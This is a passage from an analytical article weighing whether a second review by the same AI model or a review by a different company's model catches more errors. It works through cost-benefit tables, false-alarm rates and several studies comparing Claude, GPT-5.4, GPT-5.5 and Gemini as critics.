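extra real faults found × cost of a missed fault > price of the pass + false alarms × cost of handling one.

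"Extra" means faults that the earlier passes missed. A fault that both critics find counts only once.

In Song's main comparison, a second fresh Claude review found 8 errors that the first had missed, bringing the pair to 42.7% of the total. A GPT-5.4 review in place of the second Claude review found 29, bringing that pair to 56.7%. Across the thirty pieces, that is 0.27 more errors per piece with Claude and 0.97 with GPT-5.4. The average precision and recall imply about three false alarms per piece for a Claude review and about five for a GPT-5.4 review.

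Song couldn't report the cost of the reviews, so the prices here are assumptions. Suppose either review costs $1 to run and each false alarm takes five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, or $5. Suppose also that none of the second critic's false alarms repeats one the person has already dismissed.

| | Second Claude review | GPT-5.4 review |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real faults per piece | 0.27 | 0.97 |
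| False alarms per piece | 3 | 5 |
| Cost of the pass and its false alarms | $16 | $26 |
| Worth adding if a missed fault costs more than | $60 | $27 |

Nearly all the cost is people's time, so a cheaper model would save very little, while a critic that raised half as many false alarms would save a lot. If each review cost $20 instead of $1, the two thresholds would rise to about $131 and $47.

#### Where the choice flips

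If a missed fault costs $100, the second Claude review gains about $11 per piece and the GPT-5.4 review about $71. Running Claude twice is therefore the better choice if using a second company adds more than the $60 difference to the cost of each piece. Suppose getting permission to use another company's model takes one eight-hour day, which costs $480 at the same hourly rate. Someone with five pieces to review would pay an extra $96 per piece and would do better to run Claude twice. With fifty pieces, the extra cost falls below $10 each, and GPT-5.4 is the better choice.

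The choice also depends on how capable the critic is. GPT-5.4 found 29 additional errors. If finding each error is worth $100, GPT-5.4 would have been a worse choice than the second Claude review had it found fewer than 11. A weaker model could easily find that few.

The thresholds in the table are less reliable than the gap between the two options. Claude's first review was the best of its three, which left little for the second to add. In the opposite order, the second review would have found at least 27 more errors and been worth its cost if finding each error was worth about $18. But the best mixed pair found 21 more errors than the best Claude pair, and the worst mixed pair found 22 more than the worst Claude pair, so GPT-5.4's lead doesn't depend on the order.

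But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the calculation supports paying for GPT-5.4 more than it supports mixing models. It also gives every fault the same weight, even though finding one security flaw can justify a hundred reviews that find only misspelt names.

The table has no column for a hostile checklist because Song didn't test one. A checklist costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and maintain it, and it can increase false alarms as well as recall. Anyone can fill in the missing column by running the checklist on work with known faults and counting the faults and false alarms it adds to those from an ordinary review.

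### Tests that vary both the model and the instructions

The planted-error test by Zubeldia and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, because three models each reviewed the same papers with both a one-sentence request and a long, detailed prompt. The table shows how many percentage points each change of model or prompt would add for someone who starts with Claude Opus 4.7 and the one-sentence request.

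| Change | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Claude, use the long prompt | +17 | +28 |
| Switch to GPT-5.5, keep the short request | +24 | +20 |
| Switch to GPT-5.5 and use the long prompt | +25 | +37 |

Neither change was the better choice in both fields. In astrophysics, the long prompt added almost nothing after the user switched to GPT-5.5, while in machine learning the two changes worked well together. The choice of model matters more than the table shows, because switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro with the short request would have lost 25 points in astrophysics and 33 in machine learning.

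But people wrote those papers, so the test can't show whether a model has trouble finding its own mistakes. The long prompt also had an advantage because it covered the types of error that were planted. In Kwon's software test, a larger model helped but the detailed protocol didn't.

One of Song's smaller checks does involve models reviewing their own work. It used published reviews of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2, 649 of which contained errors. The two same-model reviews differed only in the wording of the prompt, so replacing one of them with a review by Claude 3 Opus in effect compared new wording with a new model. The replacement hardly changed average recall.

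That average combines two opposite effects. Switching to Claude raised recall on GPT-4's responses and lowered it on Llama's, and the false alarm rate moved in the same direction each time. Claude may have been more willing to object than GPT-4 and less willing than Llama, without being better at recognising errors. Changing the wording is also a much smaller step than adding a hostile checklist.

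Song's security audit also varied both the model and the instructions. The models' findings overlapped least when they reviewed the libraries as architects, considering the overall design, and most when they looked for ways to attack the code. A second model may therefore add more to an open-ended judgement of design than to a search with well-known steps, though nobody checked which findings were real.

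The comparison between the two remedies is indirect because none of these studies tests both a generator given a hostile checklist and an outside critic given an ordinary request on the generator's own natural mistakes.

### The best case for each

The best argument for staying with one model is that a second critic can make the work worse. In one of the programming studies, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it repaired. A user who keeps the strongest model avoids handing its work to a weaker reviewer. The generator also tends to recognize its developer's own tools, which outside critics sometimes report as nonexistent. In Song's experiment, Claude did best on its own programs. Using one model is also simpler, because it needs only one contract and one set of instructions, and no new company reads the work. When a team keeps seeing the same kind of fault, one well-chosen checklist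 question may be enough.

The best argument for using a second model is that some mistakes recur when the same model tries again. In paddo's developer log, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a task. Each new attempt costs money without fixing such mistakes. A checklist helps only if someone thinks of the right question and the model knows the answer.

In Song's results, this argument is strongest for people who would otherwise ask for a second review in the same conversation. Two reviews by Claude in its working session matched 53 of the 150 errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 matched 77, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 26). Some of that gain must come from GPT-5.4's ability and from its not having seen the conversation, but a user who pastes the work into GPT-5.4 gets those benefits too.

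A good checklist is still worth writing first, because it costs little to try and can be given to a second model later. If the first model keeps missing serious faults with a checklist in a fresh session, testing a second model on those faults will show whether it can catch them.
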